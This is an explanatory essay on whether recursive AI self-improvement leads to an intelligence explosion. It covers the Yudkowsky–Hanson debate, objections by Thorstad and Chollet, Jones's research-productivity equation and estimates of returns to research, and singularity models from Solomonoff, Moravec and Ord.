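- With *k* below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that work of 1,000 units brings a gain equal to its logarithm, which is 3. Reinvesting the gain makes 1,003 units, whose logarithm is about 3.0013, and after that almost nothing changes.
- With *k* just above 1 there is "intelligence combustion". AI adds to a world economy that already grows by reinvestment, and growth speeds up gradually as machines do more of the work.
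- With *k* far above 1 and a short delay there is an "intelligence explosion", in which one system reinvests its gains quickly enough to leave everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky expects the last of these. His main evidence is human evolution. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the one before, natural selection should have needed far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He admits that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which makes the record hard to interpret. The record also stops at the human level, and the disagreement is about what happens above it. There he relies on signs that the brain is poorly designed, such as most people's inability to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. These signs suggest that the human brain can be improved on, but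 they don't show how much work each improvement would take.

Yudkowsky also thinks that Good's condition is stricter than necessary, because a machine that is only very good at AI research could start the process before it surpasses people in everything else. He roughly guesses that the threshold lies somewhere between an improved optimising compiler and a machine that works like a sped-up von Neumann running in many copies. As in his 2008 post, he expects a system below the threshold to stall unless people help it, and one above it to take off. Today's AI research doesn't test that prediction, because people still share the work with AI systems.

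### One system or a whole economy?

Even if returns are high, the gains could go to one machine or spread to many. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman, and again in person in 2011. A book now collects the posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, which he called a "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate.

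According to Yudkowsky, who says Hanson had not confirmed his account as fair, Hanson saw AI as one more contributor to a very large economy. He thought no single project could supply more than a tiny share of progress in computer science, and that human-level AI wouldn't change that. Hanson did expect fast growth, but across the whole economy. He had modelled an economy in which people copy scanned human brains as software, and concluded that it might double in size in anywhere from a month to a year.

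The dispute depends on how easily improvements spread. Knowledge compounds within a country too, but the leading economy doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because other countries can copy what it learns. Yudkowsky notes that when he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year, compared with 3% for Australia, because China was catching up on existing knowledge. Our ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because genes for better brains did not cross between the species. So Yudkowsky asks whether improvements to an AI will spread to others, as knowledge spreads between countries, or stay with that AI, as genes stay within a species.

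Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay within the project that made them, because projects in 2013 used such different designs that one could hardly use another's code, and because a leader might keep its discoveries secret. If returns are also high enough, a seven-day lead can grow until the leader can stop its rivals. Hanson replied that success would reduce the variety of designs, after which systems could trade improvements, and that the owner of a good discovery usually earns more by selling it widely. Yudkowsky partly agreed, since chess programs had improved faster once their developers began to share code.

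The evidence since then is mixed. Most leading systems are now neural networks of broadly similar design, which favours Hanson, but the companies that build them keep many of their methods secret, which favours Yudkowsky.

The two also disagreed about method. Hanson extrapolated from growth rates that economists had observed. Yudkowsky argued that this record can't show what happens when the thinkers themselves change, because it comes from people whose brains stayed the same. He also complained that everyone who forecasts from past cases picks different ones: Kurzweil uses Moore's law, Hanson uses events such as the invention of agriculture, and one online critic used failed prophecies of a new world. Hanson answered that every model leaves something out, and that omitting faster or larger brains didn't mean he thought them negligible. Yudkowsky still believed that the omission biased the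 estimate downwards. He was probably right about the direction, though he offered no growth rate of his own.

### Thorstad's case for slower growth

Thorstad disputes the growth rates that an explosion would require, though he grants that machines may reach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a meaningful idea. He argues that a claim of fast growth over several orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs equally strong evidence. For instance, a well-known 1960 model extrapolated past population growth to an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed.

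Thorstad expects progress to slow mainly because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The research effort needed to keep Moore's law on schedule rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that handing the research to machines won't remove this difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves. He also cites bottlenecks and physical limits.

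Progress would not necessarily slow, because Thorstad's figures measure how much a fixed amount of research produces, and in a self-improving loop the amount of research grows too. If the next improvement is 50% harder to find but the last one doubled the research that AI systems can do, the next one will come sooner. In his chip figures, research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. If research effort had grown in step with transistor counts, it would have grown far more than those doublings required.

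Thorstad's best argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistors per chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. If research ability follows the same pattern, faster chips won't produce the extra research that recursive self-improvement requires.

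Again, how much the survey supports this depends on the scale. Chess and Go players receive Elo ratings, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Yudkowsky also reports that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware, so hardware is not the only source of gains. But neither reply shows that research ability rises in proportion to anything, and finding that out requires measuring research itself.

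Thorstad makes a related criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort that people and machines apply, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. If optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance is constant, *I* grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and growth is faster than any exponential. Bostrom supported falling recalcitrance by citing a history of capacity doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but effort actually rose eighteenfold. Without that support, the equation gives no reason to prefer the explosive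 case.

### Chollet's objection from environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued against an explosion in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He held that intelligence is always fitted to a particular environment, so "more intelligence" in general has no clear meaning. He also thought that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, tools, books and institutions. In his view, individual brains do not design cleverer ones, but civilisation as a whole improves its own ability to solve problems and has long done so without an explosion. He judged that science had progressed at a roughly steady rate while the people and money devoted to it grew exponentially.

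Chollet relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when you average over every conceivable problem. Yudkowsky replied the same year that we only face problems from the actual world, which has regularities, and that a mind that finds them more efficiently will do better almost everywhere. He had written in 2013 that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

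In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky answers the point about civilisation much as he did on Overcoming Bias in 2008, by arguing that people's tools had improved while their brains had not. On this view, a civilisation whose thinkers stay the same is a poor guide to one that can improve its thinkers. This weakens Chollet's comparison, but civilisation is still the only large system known to have improved itself over centuries, and Yudkowsky has no example of the process he predicts.

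Chollet is also partly right about the environment. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players after days of play against itself, without learning from any human games, so a machine doesn't always need human culture. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas an AI system usually has to train a model to find out whether a new training method works.

### Which premises can evidence settle?

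Some parts of the argument depend on definitions or arithmetic:

- Whether intelligence is one quantity, and whether good behaviour is enough for it. Chalmers's restatement in terms of G and H avoids the question.
- Whether the first AI+ is better than its creator. This is true by definition in his argument.
- Whether enough gains of a fixed percentage add up to superintelligence. Once everyone accepts a scale, they do.

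Researchers can test other parts, at least roughly:

- Whether engineers can extend the methods that produce AI. They can see whether better algorithms and more training keep raising performance, including on tasks where people no longer lead.
- Whether proportionality holds. The test is how much research a more capable system adds, compared with how much harder the next improvement has become.
- Whether skill at AI research brings other skills with it.
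- How long each generation takes, and how much of that time goes on waiting for experiments or chips.
- How quickly rivals match a leader's improvements, which bears on the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

A few premises belong in neither list. Whether governments, companies or the machines themselves will choose to stop depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Evidence about human-level systems could show that the gains are already shrinking, but it can't establish that proportionality would last another fifty generations.

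## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fizzle out?

Chalmers's chain of machines becomes an explosion only if the gains do not shrink too quickly. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation to explain how human researchers raise the productivity of a whole economy. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement replace those researchers with AI systems, which gives a simple condition for progress to speed up.

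### Jones's equation

Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers. Then

rate of improvement in A = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) is each researcher's productivity, and the other two Greek letters represent two ways research can produce less than expected.

λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them duplicate one another's work, so λ is usually below 1. With λ = 0.75, doubling the staff multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.75, or about 1.68. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

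β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With β = 0.5, each time A doubles, the growth rate a given team can achieve falls to 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, of its previous value. Economists call this "fishing out", after a pond where anglers have already caught the easy fish.

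The economist Paul Romer's earlier theory, from 1990, in effect sets β to 0 and λ to 1, so a team of fixed size produces the same percentage growth forever. In Jones's version, the same team's percentage growth keeps slowing, and growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. Jones suggested that the number of researchers had kept rising because better technology allowed the population to grow.

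Suppose that L grows at a steady rate. Growth in A then settles at the rate where the two effects cancel, so that λ × (growth rate of L) = β × (growth rate of A). Rearranging gives

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L = λ ÷ β

This ratio, called the *returns to research* or r, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year improves technology by 2% a year.

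### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now let A be algorithmic efficiency, and let AI systems do all the research. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is therefore L = C × A, where C is the amount of compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement in A = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, whether progress accelerates depends on the sign of λ−β. Each improvement in efficiency raises the growth rate by adding researchers and lowers it by making the next idea harder to find. If λ is larger than β, the first effect is stronger and progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is larger, growth slows down. The condition for acceleration is therefore r = λ/β > 1.

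Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β in the first of these two equations, rather than for the returns to research. Both quantities equal 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same threshold, but away from it their values usually differ. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, for example, the returns to research are 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. Values of r from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

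The simplest model also makes strong assumptions, including that no people do research and that compute for experiments never runs short. If people do research too, L is the sum of human and AI labour, so the feedback is weak while people do most of the work and approaches the strength given by the formula as the AI share grows.

A third assumption, that AI researchers become more numerous but never more intelligent, makes the model too cautious. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards the model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But this leaves the intelligence explosion that Good and Vinge described unmodelled.

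Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, in which r is one of three factors that must multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research, r;
- the percentage rise in research effort that a 1% rise in AI capability brings;
- the percentage rise in AI capability that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency brings.

In the simplest model, doubling efficiency doubles research labour, which in effect sets the product of the second and third factors to 1. If that product were only 0.6, an r of 1.5 would give an overall product of 0.9, and progress would slow. Cunningham and colleagues' rough 2026 calibration puts the overall product below 1 at present, but rising.

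### Two worked cases

Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months. In the first case, λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.5. When efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too, and the growth rate changes as follows:

1. Twice as many researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^0.75 = 1.68.
2. Harder ideas multiply it by 2^(−0.5) = 0.71.
3. Together they multiply it by 2^0.25 = 1.19.

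Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.19, or 0.841, of the time that the previous one took. The second takes 10.1 months, the third 8.5, and so on. Ten doublings take

12 × (1 − 0.841^10) ÷ (1 − 0.841) ≈ 62 months

In the second case, the values are swapped, so λ is 0.5, β is 0.75 and r is 0.67. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 1.41 and harder ideas multiply it by 0.59, for a net factor of 0.841. Each doubling takes 1.189 times as long as the one before, and the same sum comes to about 295 months.

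| Doubling | r = 1.5: months for this doubling | r = 1.5: total | r = 0.67: months for this doubling | r = 0.67: total | Steady exponential: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 24 |
| 3rd | 8.5 | 30.6 | 17.0 | 43.2 | 36 |
| 5th | 6.0 | 43.7 | 24.0 | 87.4 | 60 |
| 10th | 2.5 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 295.3 | 120 |

Ten doublings, which make a system about a thousand times as efficient, take roughly five, ten or 25 years in the three cases. If the first case continued forever, the doublings would shorten so quickly that the formula would give infinite efficiency at a finite date. This raises the separate question of how short one cycle of self-improvement can be.

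In the second case, progress fizzles out only in the sense that its percentage growth rate falls. Efficiency keeps growing without limit, roughly as the fourth power of time. AI researchers can still speed up progress a great deal without setting off an explosion. A human team of fixed size that faced the same β of 0.75 and also took 12 months over the first doubling would need about 264 years for ten doublings, compared with 25 years for the AI system.

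The value of r determines which side of the threshold a process is on, but the speed at which it moves away depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is again 1.5, but the difference is only 0.1, and ten doublings take about 90 months instead of 62.

The exponents may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, cutting the first one's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up while the first algorithm still had room to improve and then slow down, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". A measurement of r taken during the spurt would be a misleading guide to later progress.

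### How researchers estimate r

The easiest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. This works when both have grown exponentially for a long time. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compare this shortcut with more careful methods. When there is plenty of data, they add random variation to Jones's equation and find the values of λ and β that make the observed history most likely. When there is very little, they start with a wide range of possible values and use the data to narrow it.

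The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020). For the US economy as a whole, they measured output by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. They measured research effort as spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so the shortcut gives an r of about 0.27. Their own method, which assumed λ is 1, gave about 0.32.

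These figures are far below 1, but the threshold of 1 applies to a loop in which only better software feeds back. Erdil and colleagues work out the condition for an economy that also reinvests its output in machinery and uses the machinery for research. Growth then explodes if r + α is above 1, where α is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machinery rises by 1%. Economists commonly put α at about a third, which leaves the total well short of 1. If machines could do all the work, doubling the machines would double output, so α would be 1 and any positive r would be enough. That larger loop would run more slowly than a software-only loop because it requires building factories.

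Ideas can also become harder to find without growth slowing in the software loop. They become harder to find whenever β is above 0, but growth slows only if β is above λ. In the chip figures that Thorstad cites, transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so the shortcut gives an r of about 5 even though ideas did become harder to find.

Erdil and colleagues then tested whether the American productivity figures support Jones's equation. Their best fit gave an r of 0.25, close to the earlier estimate, but they could not rule out that λ is 0, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Such a simple hypothesis should be easy to reject if the research measure is good. They also could not separate λ from β, because research effort and productivity rose almost in step. The 67 years of data were about as informative for separating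 them as three unrelated observations.

The figure of 0.3 depends on a prior belief that this kind of research drives this kind of productivity. Someone who holds that belief can trust the ratio fairly well. Others have criticized the choice of research measure, especially for chips, and the weak statistical link strengthens their criticism.

### Estimates for software

Evidence from software is more relevant to the self-improvement loop. Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength into efficiency by working out how much faster a computer would have to run to produce the same gain, and found that about 99 Elo points correspond to one doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of batches of test games, or "tests", that the project completed each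 day.

The fit gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83. The standard error on r was 0.15, so its true value could easily be 1 or slightly more. Even if r is exactly 0.83, growth would slow only gently, because λ and β are so close. If the first doubling took 12 months, the first ten would take about 158 months, compared with 120 under steady exponential growth.

Chess also shows that the shortcut can be badly wrong. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value and on the other side of the threshold. The shortcut attributes all the progress to growth in effort, but when λ is small, sustained effort at a constant level would have produced much of that progress anyway.

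For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had little data beyond an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published on each subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
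| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best allocation under fixed constraints) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that estimate has the weakest data. Its doubling time combines a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware with the usual figure of two years for hardware to double. In reinforcement learning, "efficiency" means how few attempts a system needs to learn a task, not how much compute it uses.

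The starting assumptions matter too. Before looking at any data, Erdil and colleagues gave r a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. One observation per field narrowed this range a great deal, but it could not show whether Jones's equation describes the field. The separate estimates of λ are a warning sign because all four have medians above 1, which would mean that extra researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. The ranges are so wide that this more likely reflects a lack of data than a real effect.

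### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

Some of the spread is probably real, because fields differ in how much easy progress remains, but much of it comes from choices about what to count.

Counting effort narrowly tends to lower r, because a new speciality starts small and grows quickly. The computer vision figures imply that the number of authors who combined vision with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, grew by almost 90% a year. If the number of all vision researchers had grown by 30% a year, using that wider group would give an r of about 3.5 instead of 1.45 for the same progress. Both groups could plausibly have contributed, and a single observation is not enough to decide which one to use.

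Output is similarly hard to measure. An improvement that saves half the compute on a large problem may save nothing on a small one, so no single number captures efficiency. Effort may also respond to progress. If volunteers run more tests when a chess program is improving quickly, estimates of the effect of testing can be too high.

Figures from the AI companies show how much depends on these choices. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the total stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Another estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. As an illustration, give staff a weight of one third with growth of 2.5-fold, and chips a weight of two thirds. Research effort then grew about threefold a year. The published estimates of algorithmic progress give very different values of r when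 set against it:

| Estimate of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 |

These values come from the same shortcut that gave misleading results in chess, so none is a good estimate by itself. They also leave out the compute companies use to run AI systems as research assistants, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no data. If that compute has grown faster than the other inputs, effort has risen more than threefold a year and each r in the table is too high. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how much they spend on each input and how much compute they used to train their recent models.

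These numbers are also hard to apply to the loop because they measure different inputs. The simplest model multiplies only the number of researchers, while the effort measured in chess was the number of tests, and in the laboratories it was mostly chips. An r that describes the effect of doubling staff, chips and experiments together will overstate the effect of doubling the AI researchers alone, unless better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs at the same pace.

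In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson drew on the estimates by Erdil and colleagues but took a more optimistic view of r. They judged that r could well be above 1, which would make a "software intelligence explosion" a serious possibility. Such an explosion would come from better algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson's conclusion should not count as a second measurement, since it relies on much of the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite both papers for the less contentious finding that algorithmic progress would not accelerate without AI joining the research.

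### How fast and how large?

Even an exact value of r would leave two questions open. One is how fast progress is when AI takes over the research. Suppose human researchers doubled algorithmic efficiency once a year and the AI systems start out five times as fast. Every time in the worked cases is then divided by five. Ten doublings, which would have taken people ten years, take about 12 months if r is 1.5, 24 months if r is 1 and 59 months if r is 0.67. In the last case, progress slows from the start, but the first year still brings almost four years' worth at the old pace.

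The outcome also depends on how much room for improvement is left. If algorithms can only double in efficiency five more times, the first case reaches the limit in under nine months and then stops. With a limit that close, a high r would produce a short burst of modest gains. A low r with a distant limit could eventually lead much further.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, combined these three uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result. The quantities were the initial speed-up from fully automating AI research, the returns to research, and the distance to the limits of software. They used values of r both above and below 1.

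They estimated a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that they would fit in more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent rate, which came from both more chips and better algorithms, so software improvements alone would have to match the gains from both. The estimates assume that AI has already fully automated the research, and don't include the probability that this will happen.

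These percentages reflect the modellers' judgement about three inputs, of which the distance to the limits is the most speculative. The modellers estimated that distance by asking various people how far algorithms could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then having reviewers check the answers. In a comment on the paper, Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty is "way bigger" than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range could also include limits closer to today's algorithms, which would make more of the simulated explosions small.

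## Could growth become infinite, and where would it stop?

When r is above 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time than the last, and the simplest model reaches infinite efficiency at a finite date. Ord calls this kind of growth *singular*. The model implies extremely fast progress shortly before that date, though infinite efficiency is not a serious forecast. How closely a real improvement loop could follow this curve depends on how short the loop can get and how much room for improvement there is.

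### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the pace depends on the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once artificial scientists match the human community in capacity, the cost should halve every two years. The same budget then buys more artificial scientists, who make computers cheaper still.

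Let c be the size of the whole community, starting at 1, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial scientists. Then

rate of change of c = R · x

growth rate of x = 0.173 · c

With the constant 0.173, the cost halves every four years if c stays at 1. Together, the two equations imply that c grows at a rate that rises with c², so c reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

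Spending has relatively little effect on that date. If a year's budget buys artificial scientists equal to the whole human scientific community at starting prices (R = 1), growth becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21.5 years.

Solomonoff did not expect an infinite community of scientists. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He thought the weakest assumption was the steady fall in cost, which had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case. He compared the effect to receiving a century's inventions, from aeroplanes to lasers, in a single year.

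In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that doubling a machine's capacity would more than double its scientific output, because its parts could share their work in every detail. In Jones's equation, this would put λ above 1, whereas economists usually assume that extra researchers get in one another's way. He based the suggestion on how poorly human scientists communicate and had no measurements to support it.

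Ord's simpler version of the model is the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, in which AI does all the research that keeps computing speeds doubling. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on), so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

### How little feedback is enough?

Moravec found that a singularity does not require speeds to double each generation. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to produce the next. If the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first, the waits are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. A thousand generations take about 15 years. The waits keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. If the *n*th generation is instead *n*² times as fast, all the waits add up to about 3.3 years, and the model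 has a singularity.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing power, V. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, V = 1 ÷ (time left before the singularity). V is then 0.1 with ten units of time left, 1 with one unit left and 10 with a tenth of a unit left. The model still has a singularity if people work alongside the computers.

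Moravec admitted that this was too optimistic. Gains multiply when discoveries are independent, such as a better algorithm and a faster circuit, but much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, but if it rises with the square of knowledge, growth again reaches a singularity. In the 1999 mailing-list exchange *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to computing power because of diminishing returns and the cost of coordinating ever more computers. Jones's equation represents these two effects with β and λ.

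*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gives the exact threshold for a singularity. If a quantity x grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power, any power above 1 makes x infinite in a finite time. Starting from x = 1, the singularity comes at time 1 for a power of 2, time 10 for a power of 1.1, and time 100 for a power of 1.01. With a power of exactly 1, growth is exponential and there is no singularity.

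### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Between those two cases lies a kind of growth that models using only powers leave out. Ord's example is

rate of improvement in A = A · log A

The logarithm keeps rising, so the percentage growth rate does too, and A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A never reaches infinity, because the *n*th doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/*n*, and those times add up without limit, like the waits for Moravec's machines that were only *n* times as fast. If the speed is instead proportional to A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is finite and A becomes infinite.

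The table compares the two kinds of growth, with constants chosen so that both start at 2 and the second reaches infinity in year 6.

| Year | Speed proportional to A · log A | Speed proportional to A² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 256 | 4 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 6 |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 12 |
| 6 | 18 billion billion | infinite |

For most of the six years, the curve that never becomes infinite is far ahead. An observer in year 5 who knew only the values of A would probably guess wrong about which curve becomes infinite.

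Ord thinks A · log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes a little more as the community grows, because researchers learn from one another. He concedes that diminishing returns could easily push growth out of this narrow range.

He later found that Kurzweil, in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, had preferred the same formula for much the same reason. Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with dating the Singularity, thought this kind of growth was already visible in long-run data. He doubted that growth would reach a mathematical singularity, because he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

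### Improvement comes in steps

All the equations so far assume that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, researchers must design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. Ord compares this delay with audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Each step in an AI improvement loop may take months or years.

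Growth that happens in steps is much harder to make infinite in a finite time. Suppose A starts at 1 and each step adds A² to it, giving 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the smooth version, where A grows at a rate of A², it reaches infinity at time 1, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. Whatever rule sets the size of the steps, the stepwise version is finite at every date, because only a finite number of steps come before it and each adds a finite amount.

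So the steps themselves must get shorter. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time*, and proves that growth in such a model is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains add up to an infinite total. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

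Growth is singular only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up without limit, and far exceeding one condition cannot make up for missing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* months and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all in about two months. This growth is not singular, because the generation times have no finite total. In his other example, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 months and adds only 1/*n* to A. The generation times add up to about 100 months and the gains add up without limit, so the growth is singular. Yet with one month left, A has risen by only about 460.

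Knowing whether growth is singular therefore helps little in predicting how much will happen in any period that people care about. The theorem is more useful for what it shows about generation time, the time one improvement loop takes. Models often use the doubling time instead, which can shrink towards zero while the loop stays the same length. Suppose each loop takes a month and the gains are twofold, then fourfold, then sixteenfold, with the number of doublings itself doubling each time. The tenth loop contains 512 doublings, or one about every 86 minutes, but the improved system still can't start on the next improvement until the month ends.

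### A one-month floor

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could shrink towards zero. Some loops are already short, such as an AI system redesigning its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But these improvements soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Developing better methods for the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. AI could shorten all of these loops, but each probably has some minimum length.

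A minimum changes Ord's version of Solomonoff's model a great deal. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month:

| Doubling | No floor: length in months | No floor: total | One-month floor: length in months | One-month floor: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3rd | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4th | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 46.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
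| 6th | 0.75 | 47.25 | 1 | 47.5 |
| 10th | 0.05 | 47.95 | 1 | 51.5 |
| 20th | under two minutes | just under 48 | 1 | 61.5 |

The two cases are identical for 46.5 months. Without the floor, infinitely many more doublings happen in the next month and a half. With it, computing speed doubles once a month from then on, which is only exponential growth but still a 4,096-fold increase every year.

The floor's effect also depends on how much hardware can still improve. The floor delays the end by three and a half months if hardware can improve only a thousandfold, or ten doublings, and by more than a year if it can improve a millionfold.

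This floor applies to doublings because each trip round the loop in the example produces exactly one doubling. If later trips brought larger gains, progress could keep accelerating despite the floor, though it could not become infinite in a finite time. If each trip added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear.

### When infinity is only a matter of units

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of a set of tasks correctly and improves by two percentage points a month, reaching 100% in month five. Over the same period, the average number of tasks per failure goes 10, 12.5, 16.7, 25, 50 and then infinity. This second measure reaches a singularity in month five simply because the system has stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

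Physicists have long had to distinguish real singularities from those produced by a choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a real singularity at the centre and another at the event horizon, which physicists took decades to trace to his coordinates. Ord applies the same distinction to AI, using the mean time between failures as his example.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like that measure. An infinite horizon would mean a model could do the kinds of task in METR's tests, at any length, with perfect reliability. The model could still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently from a few examples. A rising horizon also does not by itself shorten the improvement loop, because it measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work.

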